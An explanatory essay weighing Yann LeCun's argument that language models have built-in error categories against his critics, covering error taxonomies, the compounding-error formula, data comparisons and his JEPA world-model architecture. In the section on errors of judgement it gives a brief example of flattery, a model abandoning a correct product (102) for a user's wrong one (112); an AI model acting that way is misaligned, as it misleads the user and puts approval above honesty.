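# Whether Deep Learning Can Outgrow Its Characteristic Errors: Yann LeCun and His Critics

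## The question and its terms

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models make mistakes that users have learned to recognise. They invent facts, lose track during long tasks, fail on problems unlike those in their training data and misjudge physical situations. Researchers disagree about whether these mistakes come from the technology's immaturity or from the method itself.

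Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs, holds that some of deep learning's characteristic errors come from the method, and he is developing a different design, JEPA, meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Brown University (2026), reporting on one of his lectures, wrote that he considers language models "essentially a dead end". Some of his critics expect larger models and further training to remove the errors. Others want to add explicit symbols, meaning the kind of rules and variables that ordinary computer programs use.

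The disputed claim is that the current paradigm cannot eliminate certain categories of error. Whether to accept it depends a good deal on what "category", "eliminate" and "current paradigm" mean.

### How developers build a language model

The model is trained on text, which software first cuts into tokens, each about a word or part of one. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) are adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers show the network a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. After "she put the kettle on the", the network might give "stove" 40 per cent and "moon" almost nothing. If the original text has "stove", the adjustment raises that 40 per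 cent a little.

Developers repeat this on an enormous scale. In *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, LeCun says a typical model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens, and he reckons that 20 to 30 trillion covers nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

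The trained model writes by the same operation. It reads the prompt and computes a probability for each possible next token; the software picks one, usually with an element of chance, and adds it to the text. Then the model reads the whole text again, including the token it has just produced. Engineers call such a model autoregressive. In symbols, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product of n conditional probabilities:

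P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because the model picks tokens partly by chance, it can answer the same question differently on different runs. A wrong token becomes part of the input for every token after it. The basic procedure has no step for deleting that token, although the model can then write that the last line was mistaken.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers therefore train it further, largely with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

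Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and argued that it fit each line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, then answered "coffee bean".

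Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text. Some of these additions are verifiers, which are separate checks that report whether a step is right, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics.

### Errors and error categories

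Fabrication is a confident false statement that a model has invented; most of the literature calls it hallucination. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) warns researchers who extract data from medical records that models produce plausible content that is not in the source. A typical case would be a model that reports a percentage for a patient's heart function from a note that contains no such measurement.

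Drift occurs when a later part of an output loses something that an earlier part had right. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all the positive whole numbers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2001. Its working found 10, 10 and 1 in all three orders, but its final line gave only one of them. Drift matters more in a programming job of several days than in a page of algebra, because forgetting a requirement can spoil all the work built on that mistake.

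The same paper has a good example of failure on an unfamiliar problem. A model had to count the regions into which nine planes cut space, and it treated the problem as the textbook one. It used the formula for planes in general position, a condition that rules out parallel planes among other things, but these nine did not meet the condition. The model answered 166, and the correct count was 48.

An example of physical misjudgement would be a model that, when directing a robot to clear a table, has it lift a tray of full glasses by one edge. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

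Errors of judgement are a looser group. One is flattery, as when a model correctly gives 17 × 6 as 102 but, when the user says the answer is 112, apologises and switches to it. Another is overconfidence, as when a model gives its confidence as 99 per cent on answers that are right 70 per cent of the time.

Any of these errors can be random or systematic. If a model works out the same multiplication a hundred times and gives four different wrong products on four of the runs, those errors are random, and asking five times and taking the most common answer will remove nearly all of them. If it applies the general-position formula whenever a problem mentions planes, the error is systematic, and the most common of five answers will be the same wrong number. Most of the argument with LeCun concerns systematic errors, but he thinks random ones matter too, because small chances of error compound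 over a long output.

An error category is a group of mistakes with a shared cause, which nobody observes directly. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) separate four things that discussions of error tend to conflate: the individual failures, the labels researchers give them, the hidden causes that the labels approximate, and the engineering fixes. LeCun's claim is about the causes, but published counts are of the labels.

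### What happens when a model sorts the failures

ErrorMap, the method of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, is the broadest attempt so far to produce such labels. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures, some 7,000 in all, from 83 models and 35 datasets covering mathematics, medicine, code, tables and software tool use. For each failure, they gave a judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The judge listed what a correct solution needed, checked the wrong answer against that list, and gave the first major error a short label. It then grouped the labels into categories, revised the grouping batch by batch, and assigned each failure to one category. The result is ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 categories.

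| Category | Share of failures, 35 datasets | Share on three hard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misread specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

The most common failure was omission, in which models left out something the question had asked for. Researchers study this fault far less than fabrication. But the shares depend heavily on the questions. Logical errors rise from 9 per cent to 35 in the right-hand column, which covers the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH. The low figure for factual errors does not show that fabrication is rare in ordinary use, because few of the datasets test recall of obscure facts. The models the paper names, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also well behind those of late 2026.

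To check how well the errors had been sorted, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had a second model compare each assigned label with another drawn at random. It picked the assigned label 92 per cent of the time, but this is a fairly easy test because a random label is often absurd. When they reworded the judge's instructions and examined 100 pairs of labels by hand, a quarter of the pairs named different errors. One of their printed examples contains a plain mistake by the judge. DeepSeek-V3 was asked which Soviet decision a speech by Stalin best supported, and chose the launch of Sputnik over the Warsaw Pact. The judge wrote that the answer never mentions the Warsaw Pact, but DeepSeek-V3 had named it and rejected it.

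Beesetty (2026) gave this kind of instrument a harder test in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. He gave twelve models mathematical word problems in eleven languages and used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort the failures. His main category covered cases where a model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it, much as Gemini did with the cubes. But 50.1 per cent of the failures fitted more than one category, so the result depended on which category the software checked first. Changing only the order moved the main category's share from 26.4 to 76.4 per cent.

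Beesetty then asked native speakers to judge a sample of the same answers. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The speakers and the judge model agreed at 0.932 on whether an answer was correct, but at only 0.093 on whether the failure belonged to the category. The original prompt was largely responsible for the low figure. Two speakers working independently agreed on the category at 0.659, and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one of them at 0.636 once it had the same instructions as the humans.

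Matching totals do not show that individual errors were labelled correctly either. ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro resembles one made by hand, which counts in its favour. But in Beesetty's data, excluding one troublesome round of problems, the judge put 56.5 per cent of failures in the category and the speakers 48.2, while their agreement on individual answers was only 0.18. In the excluded round, the Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a clause saying that certain puppies had spots, which made the reference answer wrong for the question as written. All twelve models scored zero on those items, and the judge attributed most of the failures to faulty reasoning.

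A taxonomy like this is useful for finding neglected kinds of failure and for rough comparisons that keep the judge, its instructions and the questions fixed. It cannot show what inside the network caused a failure. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concede that one mistake may have several causes. For example, if a model generates the claim that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, the cause may be a missing fact or a confusion between two molecules' roles.

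### What "eliminate" may mean

A model might invent one in every hundred legal citations it writes. If its developers then claimed to have eliminated the problem, they could mean any of four things.

The rate may fall. If the model invented only one citation in ten thousand, it would be a hundred times better, but a service that produces a million citations a day would still produce a hundred false ones. More generally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

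The error rate may reach zero, as it does for some narrow errors. If an output must follow a strict format, software can make malformed output impossible by blocking every token that would break the format. No comparable rule identifies the tokens that would introduce false claims into an essay on case law.

One category of error may give way to another. Further training could teach the model to withhold a citation whenever it is unsure, and lawyers would then complain about missing references. Arbuzov and colleagues find this pattern across the literature on targeted fixes, where a fix removes much of the error it targets and the remaining failures belong mostly to other categories.

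Or something may catch the error before it matters. A program looks up each citation in a legal database and sends the non-existent ones back. The model invents as often as before, but the reader no longer sees the inventions. (A real case cited for a point it does not support would still get through.)

LeCun holds that more data, computing power and tuning will reduce certain errors without eliminating them. A falling error rate is therefore compatible with his position. To refute him, a critic needs other evidence, such as a rate that falls towards zero with no sign of levelling off. Equally, a few remaining errors do little to support him if a simple check catches them all.

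### What "current paradigm" may mean

The narrowest reading covers only pretraining, in which a network learns from a large body of text to predict the next token. A wider reading adds reinforcement learning and the chains of thought that reasoning models write. The widest covers the whole system, including its search engine, code interpreter and verifiers.

Suppose two people watch an AI product multiply two twelve-digit numbers. With its tools switched off, the model writes the answer digit by digit and usually gets it wrong. With the tools on, it writes one line of Python and returns the right answer. One observer concludes that the current paradigm cannot do long multiplication, referring to the network alone, while the other concludes that the problem is gone, referring to the whole product. They agree on what they saw, so more multiplication tests would not settle their disagreement.

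The whole system can still fail, because the model may not use the tool when it should or may pass it the wrong numbers. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes of deployed applications, including wrong tool calls and drift in reasoning over many steps.

LeCun's claim extends beyond pretraining to reasoning models, which he includes in the paradigm he rejects. In conversation with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he called chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way" of pushing token predictors towards reasoning. It is less clear how far he means the claim to apply to a model with a proof checker attached. The checker does not predict tokens, so an argument about the weaknesses of token prediction needs extra premises before it applies to the combined system.

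## LeCun's case that the errors are built in

LeCun has four arguments for thinking that language models will keep making certain errors. He argues that their errors compound because they write one token at a time, and that they are limited by the fixed amount of computation they use for each token. He also argues that text leaves out most of what people know, and that the method that works for text fails for video. These arguments are independent, so someone could reject the one about compounding errors and still doubt that a machine can learn to load a dishwasher by reading.

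### Errors that compound over a long answer

LeCun presented the compounding argument in 2023 at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding, a connection between words and perception. He also posted it as a short thread, which survives on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*.

We can picture every possible answer as a path through a tree. The tree forks at each token, with one branch for every token in the model's vocabulary, so it soon becomes enormous. The correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model can begin its answer with "Canberra", "The capital is" or "Not Sydney, but" and stay inside the smaller tree. The one-word answer "Sydney" leaves it.

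Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer out of the small tree. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and so on. For an answer of n tokens:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

However small e is, this probability falls towards zero as n grows. With e at 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance halves every 69 tokens. With e at 0.1 per cent, it halves every 693. (The halving length is ln 2 divided by −ln(1 − e), or about 0.693/e.) Cutting e tenfold therefore lets the model write answers only about ten times longer with the same reliability. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing a 10,000-token programming job correctly, a model could produce at most about one fatal token in 95,000.

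LeCun grants that training makes e smaller. In the thread, he wrote that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and that training on people's ratings of answers leaves the exponential divergence in place. The only solution he saw was a model that writes fluently without being autoregressive. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called autoregressive models "doomed" and the fault "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

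*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a page on Stanford's computer science site, lists three assumptions the formula needs besides an e above zero: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and an answer never recovers from an error. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption". By September 2025 he had added that assumption to the slide, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

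The multiplication is valid whether or not errors are independent, as long as e means the chance of going wrong at the next token given that the answer is still on track. But LeCun's conclusion holds only if this chance does not shrink too quickly as the answer goes on. Suppose it were 1/4 at the first token, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. The chance that the answer is still on track would level off at one half, and an answer of any length would be more likely right than wrong. Something like this could happen in a proof where the choice of method is risky and the rest is routine.

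Whether a model has recovered from an error depends partly on what counts as an error. Suppose a model writes "the answer is 15; no, 17". If the 15 counts, the model left the tree and returned, so the formula fails. But one could also say the model never left the tree, because a correct continuation was still available, in which case e counts only the mistakes that the model fails to repair. The formula then still holds, but e may be far smaller than the rate of visible slips, and only experiments on long outputs can show how much smaller.

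Fridman asked whether training might steer models toward the truth, since the training text presumably contains a lot of it. LeCun replied that there are so many possible prompts that training covers only a tiny fraction of them. Developers can tune a model for perhaps 80 per cent of what people ask, because people ask similar things, but a very long tail of other questions remains. He mentioned prompts in which random characters derailed the model, and questions that produced nonsense once someone translated a few words into another language. He made the same point two years later in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, saying that a system that seemed amazingly smart suddenly looks stupid when it gets a version of a question that nobody trained it on.

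The long tail is a better argument than the formula. It assumes only that models do badly on questions unlike those in their training, not that e is constant or that errors are permanent. Researchers can measure how badly models do on such questions, and the result may change from one generation of models to the next.

### The same computation for every token

The network produces each token by passing its input once through a fixed number of layers, such as 36 or 92 in LeCun's examples on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The computation behind an answer is therefore roughly the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens, however difficult the question is.

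Suppose a user asks a model whether 7 is prime, then whether a certain 40-digit number is prime, and insists on a one-word answer each time. The second question is much harder, but the network does the same amount of computation for both, apart from a little extra to read the longer number. LeCun adds that this would be true even of a question that no procedure can answer.

LeCun borrows the psychologists' distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and which people use for hard problems. A strong chess player can beat a weak one using System 1 alone, but has to stop and consider alternatives against an equal. In his view, language models have only System 1, so their output is reaction rather than reasoning. He compares them to someone absorbed in another task who answers an easy question without thinking about it.

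LeCun uses "reasoning" to mean search, in which one component proposes solutions and another checks them until one passes. In *Learning Abstractions* he traces the idea to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. The program was limited because the number of candidates usually grows too fast to search, as it does when one looks for the shortest route through a growing list of cities. A good search method therefore needs a way to tell which branches to ignore. LeCun says a "pure LLM" does not search at all.

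The obvious reply is chain of thought. If computation is proportional to the number of tokens, a model can do more of it by writing more, as reasoning models do. LeCun's own statement of the argument allows for this, but he told Gamble that chain of thought is very inefficient. LeCun and Manyika also discuss systems that generate many candidate answers and have a second network choose the best. LeCun no longer counts these as pure language models, and he calls their method a very primitive form of search. He wants the search to happen among abstract representations, before the system puts anything into words. He told Fridman that someone who imagines turning a water bottle through 90 degrees does not use language to do it.

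But inefficiency is a much weaker charge than impossibility. With a fixed amount of computation per token, a model cannot reliably settle a hard question in one word, though it might still do so with ten thousand words of working. To show that the errors are permanent, LeCun also needs the compounding argument, because each token that adds computation also adds a chance of error. If compounding turns out to be mild, this objection shows only that the models are inefficient.

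In March 2024 he also predicted that systems that plan their answers would appear within a few years, built on a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. The prediction has not worked out well, since the reasoning models that followed still write their chains of thought one token at a time. LeCun can answer that this is not the planning he meant, but that answer makes his prediction harder to test.

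LeCun grants that programs and mathematical proofs are a favourable case, because automatic checks let a system rate its own attempts. For most other questions, he says, a person has to judge.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument compares the data a four-year-old has seen with the text used to train a large model. In the version that IT之家 reported in November 2026, from an interview clip circulating on X, a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 trillion bytes. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which makes 115 trillion bytes. Both totals are near 100 trillion bytes, so through vision alone the child has taken in about as much raw data as the largest models are trained on in pretraining.

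LeCun used to claim a much bigger gap. In January 2024 he told TIME that the child had received 50 times as much data as the model. (The printed interview says he multiplied by 60,000 hours, but his total only works with 16,000.) The Harvard slides show that he got this number by assuming 2 million nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, or 20 megabytes a second in total, and comparing the result with 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each. The New York Academy of Sciences also reports him using 20 megabytes a second, compared with about 12 bytes a second for reading. At 20 megabytes a second, the child would receive more than 1,000 terabytes, which does not fit his newer total.

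| Version | Text, in bytes | Child's vision, in bytes | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10 trillion tokens × 2 = 0.2 × 10¹⁴ | 57.6 million s × 20 MB = 11.5 × 10¹⁴ | 58 |
| September 2025 | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| November 2026 | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 = 0.6–0.9 × 10¹⁴ | 57.6 million s × 2 MB = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3–1.9 |

The middle row gives the totals that PPC Land reported from LeCun's New York University slides. The ratio dropped from 58 to about 1 in eighteen months, largely because he cut his estimate for the optic nerve by a factor of ten, so it is not very reliable. But his conclusion does not depend on the larger number. He wants to show that a small child sees at least as much data as there is in the internet's text, which he estimated in 2024 would take one person 170,000 years to read.

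Both interviewers pointed out that raw bytes are not the same as information. TIME objected that text encodes the history of human knowledge, while a toddler's eyes take in mostly basic facts about three-dimensional space. LeCun answered that most human knowledge is not in text, because people acquire it as babies, before they can speak. Fridman said that language is already highly compressed. LeCun agreed but argued that this supports his case, because compressed data is less redundant, and models that learn by predicting one part of their input from another need redundancy.

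For example, when a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side, the frames before it disappears largely determine the frames after it returns. A system that correctly predicts the later frames has learned something about how objects persist. If the data had no redundancy, no part of it would help predict any other, and there would be nothing to learn.

That is partly right, but redundancy alone is of little use. A camera pointed at a blank wall for four years would also record 10¹⁴ bytes, nearly all redundant, and a system would learn almost nothing from them. LeCun's sum does not measure how much learnable structure the data contains, which is what matters. Children born blind are another difficulty, since they receive none of these bytes and still learn to reason. LeCun can reply that they have touch, which he says has a bandwidth similar to that of vision.

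The more serious part of the argument is about what text contains. Fridman suggested that a model could piece together how gravity works from the many jokes people make when someone knocks over a mug. LeCun thinks that most of what babies learn about objects never gets into text in any form, because people do not need to tell each other what everyone knows. He accepts that a model can learn from reading that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but he doubts that it could judge more complicated cases that no one has written about.

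LeCun has used two of these arguments to explain fabrication. He told TIME that hallucinations come from a lack of common sense about the world, and two months later he told Fridman that they come from autoregressive prediction. Both could be partly true, but they imply different remedies. Training on enough video could make a model invent much less if the cause is missing experience, but it would not help if the cause is writing token by token. Neither explanation fits an invented court case very well. Checking whether a case exists does not require understanding how objects fall, and a model can invent the case's name within its first dozen tokens, before many errors could accumulate.

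### Why the method does not carry over to video

If text leaves out too much, developers could train the same kind of network on video. LeCun says he and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, spent about ten years trying to do this.

Prediction works for text because the vocabulary is finite, with perhaps 100,000 candidates for the next token. A frame of video has far more possibilities. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number more than 24,000 digits long. The network cannot assign a probability to each, and LeCun holds that nobody knows a useful way to represent a distribution over so large a space.

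His example is a camera panning across a room. A good model might predict a wall and a light, but not the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, because nothing in the earlier frames reveals them. If its developers score it on every pixel, a huge amount of its effort goes into details no one could predict. Some developers cut the video into small squares and feed them to the network as though they were words. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says this does not work very well either, for the same reason.

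AI systems do generate convincing pictures. In the same interview, LeCun describes one method, the diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into an image in small steps without listing the probability of each possible image. His narrower complaint is about what a network learns from generating images. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that when FAIR trained networks to fill in missing parts of images, the resulting representations were poor. The same architecture was much better at recognising objects when researchers trained it on labelled pictures.

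The evidence here is ten years of disappointing results from one strong laboratory. Those results are a good reason to try LeCun's alternative, JEPA, which predicts a representation that leaves out details such as the carpet. They do not prove that predicting pixels must fail, since a larger model or a better training method could still change the result.

### How the claim has changed since 2022

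In 2022 LeCun mostly blamed the errors on language itself. He and Jake Browning argued in an essay, which The Decoder summarised, that language carries only a small part of human knowledge, so a system trained on it would never get beyond a shallow understanding, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. That year he also told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that the field's main approaches were "necessary but not sufficient".

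The claim became much broader in 2023 with the compounding formula, which applies to any long answer on any subject. In a post that October, LeCun (2023) wrote that bigger models and more data would not fix autoregressive models' limited reasoning and planning.

LeCun made the claim specific on one of his Harvard slides from March 2024. He listed these models as good for help with writing, first drafts and help with code, but not for a range of other things, including factual and consistent answers, reasoning, planning, mathematics, and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators. The item about tools is out of date, since developers now routinely connect models to them. In September 2025 he was still calling the models doomed, and he told his audience not to work on them if they were interested in human-level AI.

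During 2026 his emphasis shifted. In their interview, LeCun and Manyika discuss three limitations of language models, and the formula is not among them: the models cannot handle the unpredictable detail of physical data, they lack a world model to plan with, and nobody can train them on every question. LeCun remained as critical of the industry as before. In January he warned that it was heading for a "dead end", according to an NYU notice (2026) about an interview with the *New York Times*. In April he said at Brown University that AI systems can manipulate language but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", the university reported. By July he was telling a Paris audience that the models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

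LeCun made his clearest concession in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to IT之家, citing *The Korea Herald*, he said the method performs very well in programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but most information about the real world is far harder to predict. He is still not optimistic about the technology in general. Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu* reports that he told the French magazine *Le Point* in a November interview that only a small proportion of tasks can be automated today.

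This reverses his position on mathematics. He has also gone from accepting that models can help with code to saying that they excel at it. His view on the physical world has hardly changed since 2022, and he still thinks that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

His explanation for the exception is a little weak, because the next step of a difficult proof is not predictable in any ordinary sense. His remark to Manyika that a computer can check programs and proofs seems a better explanation. Developers can train a system on the results of those checks, and the system can discard the answers that fail.

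Either way, the concession weakens his argument. If errors compound as (1 − e)ⁿ, models should do worst on long programs, since one wrong character can break the whole thing. If models excel at them, then e has become very small, or the models correct their own mistakes, or a verifier catches what they miss. The compounding argument then no longer identifies a kind of error that the current paradigm can't outgrow, at least where answers are easy to check. LeCun's case is stronger for questions in the long tail that no program can check, and strongest for the physical world, where his arguments about data and video do not depend on the formula.

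## The architecture LeCun proposes instead

LeCun wants a machine that predicts the results of several possible actions and then takes the most promising one. A language model, by contrast, computes its next token directly from the text so far. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper on OpenReview, divides the proposed machine into six modules. LeCun acknowledged that almost all of the ideas were old and said he aimed to assemble them into one design.

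### The six modules

If a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf and a wine glass is in the way, the perception module uses the camera image to estimate the current state, such as where the cup, the glass and the gripper are. The world model predicts how a given movement would change that state. The actor proposes the movements, and the short-term memory stores past and predicted states. The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task, for example by having perception track the cup and ignore the wallpaper.

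The remaining module, the cost, gives each state a single number for how bad it is. LeCun compares this number to discomfort. It has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is hard-wired and scores the current state. In a robot, it might be high when the battery is nearly empty or when something presses too hard on the arm. The trainable critic (TC) learns from experience to predict future intrinsic costs. If dropped cups have led to high intrinsic costs before, it can give a high cost to a cup at the edge of a table, although nothing has broken yet. Each part is a weighted sum of terms, and the configurator sets the weights.

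### One planning episode

To plan, the software encodes the scene as a state, s[0]. The actor proposes several sequences of movements. For each sequence, the world model predicts the state after the first movement, then uses that prediction to work out the state after the second, and so on:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Here a[t] is the movement at step t. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the sum of these scores is the cost of the plan. Moving straight to the shelf might have a cost of 9, because the world model predicts that the glass will break. Going round the glass might have a cost of 4, and lifting the cup over it a cost of 2. The actor then tries variations on the best plan, such as lifting the cup a little higher, until it finds no improvement. The arm makes only the first movement or the first few, then perception encodes the scene again and planning restarts from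 the new state.

LeCun requires every module to be differentiable, which means software can calculate how a small change in any movement would change the total cost. The actor therefore does not have to find these variations by trial and error. The calculation works badly when the cost jumps suddenly, as it does when the cup touches the glass, and LeCun suggests other search methods for such cases.

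Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and its basic ideas date from the 1950s. Engineers have traditionally written the model and the cost function by hand, but LeCun wants the machine to learn the model and the critic.

Planning this way is slow, and with only one world model the machine can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun calls this kind of planning Mode 2, after the psychologists' System 2. Once the machine has planned a task often enough, it can train a simpler network to produce the same movements directly from the current state. He calls this faster way of acting Mode 1, and he thinks such training is how the machine would turn deliberate effort into skill.

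For longer tasks, LeCun proposes a stack of world models. In his example of a commute, the top level plans to drive to the station and catch a train, a lower level plans how to leave the house and start the car, and the lowest controls individual muscles. The upper levels leave out detail to predict further ahead. A driver can predict roughly when the car will arrive, but not every turn of the wheel on the way.

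LeCun acknowledged that he didn't know whether anyone could build such a stack and train it from video. He also called the configurator the most mysterious part of the design, and he didn't explain how it would learn to break a task into smaller ones.

### How JEPA predicts

JEPA is LeCun's proposal for the world model. Let x be the video so far and y the video that follows. One encoder turns x into a representation, s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then tries to compute s_y from s_x. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the distance D between the predictor's attempt and the real s_y:

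loss = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

The formula never compares pixels, so if the encoders leave out the leaves on a tree, the predictor is not penalized for failing to predict how they move.

The extra input z covers relevant information that x doesn't contain. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The representations might record the car's position and speed and leave out the trees, but the early frames do not show which way the driver will turn. So z can be 0 for left and 1 for right. During training, the software uses whichever value gives the lower loss. During planning, it can try both values and predict two possible futures.

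LeCun calls the lowest loss over all values of z the energy of the pair:

F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Energy is a score of compatibility, with lower energy meaning greater compatibility. A clip of the car turning left and a clip of it turning right can both have energy near zero, while a clip of the car becoming a bus should have high energy.

This differs from a language model's probabilities for the next token, which must add up to 1, so that if "stove" gains, other tokens must lose. Energies do not have to add up to anything. One can convert them into probabilities with a standard formula,

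P(y | x) = e^(−F(x, y)) ÷ (the sum of e^(−F(x, y′)) over every possible y′)

but the sum runs over every possible video, which makes it hopeless to compute. By working with energies, JEPA avoids the sum.

The drawback of this saving is that energies don't give frequencies. If turning left has an energy of 0.1 and turning right 0.2, a planner can't work out from those values how often drivers turn right. It needs probabilities because a one-in-two chance of meeting a pedestrian calls for different driving from a one-in-a-million chance. LeCun proposes drawing values of z from a probability distribution during planning, which brings probabilities back, but over a few unknowns instead of every pixel.

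JEPA also cannot easily generate y. It can score a given continuation of a video but cannot generate one, and it cannot write a sentence on its own.

### Why a constant representation scores perfectly

Suppose that both encoders output (5, 5, 5) for every video. The predictor then only has to output (5, 5, 5) as well, and the distance between two identical lists is zero. The loss is as low as it can be for every pair of clips, even a falling cup followed by a football match. Training therefore leaves the network as it is, although the network has learned nothing about the videos.

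LeCun calls this collapse. It can happen in JEPA because the network produces its own target. A language model can't collapse in this way because its target is a token from a real text, which the network cannot alter.

One remedy is to show the network mismatched pairs and train it to give them high energy. LeCun rejects this because the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He prefers to add a penalty, or regulariser, that forces the representation to carry information.

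His 2022 paper recommends a regulariser called VICReg. It measures how much each number in the representation varies across a batch of clips. If the standard deviation σ of one number falls below a threshold γ, VICReg applies a penalty of γ − σ. If the encoder outputs (5, 5, 5) for every clip, σ is zero and the penalty is at its largest. The encoder could still avoid this penalty by recording the cup's height three times, so VICReg adds a second penalty when two of the numbers rise and fall together.

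The input z can also cause a collapse. If z has as many numbers as s_y, the predictor can ignore the video and copy z, so some value of z will always give zero loss. To prevent this, developers have to restrict z, for example to a few discrete values.

Randall Balestriero and LeCun replaced VICReg's rules with a single target in *LeJEPA* (2025). Each clip's representation is a point in a space of many dimensions, and their regulariser, SIGReg, pushes the cloud of points towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell curve in every direction. They proved that this shape minimises the worst-case error on later tasks that use the representations. They tested the method on more than 60 network architectures, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters.

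Because it is difficult to check the shape of a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions, SIGReg picks random directions, typically about a thousand, and measures where the points fall along each one. It computes how far those positions depart from a Gaussian bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a cloud that matches the Gaussian along every direction also matches it as a whole. If the encoder has collapsed, all the points are in the same place, so their positions form a spike along every direction and the penalty is large.

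*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports that the cloud does not become Gaussian in practice. In an isotropic Gaussian, a point's direction from the centre is independent of its distance. In LeJEPA's clouds the two are related, because of the part of the loss that brings matching representations together. Das and Chaudhari wrote a looser regulariser that controls distance and direction separately. On the image collection ImageNet-1k, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy after 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Their result undermines the choice of an isotropic Gaussian as the target, but not the claim that a regulariser can prevent collapse.

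### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a mostly Meta team that included LeCun, tested a JEPA on real robot arms. They first trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video, with the network predicting the representations of hidden patches in each video. To prevent collapse, they took the targets from a second encoder instead of using VICReg or SIGReg. The second encoder's weights were a running average of the first one's, so the network could not adjust its targets directly.

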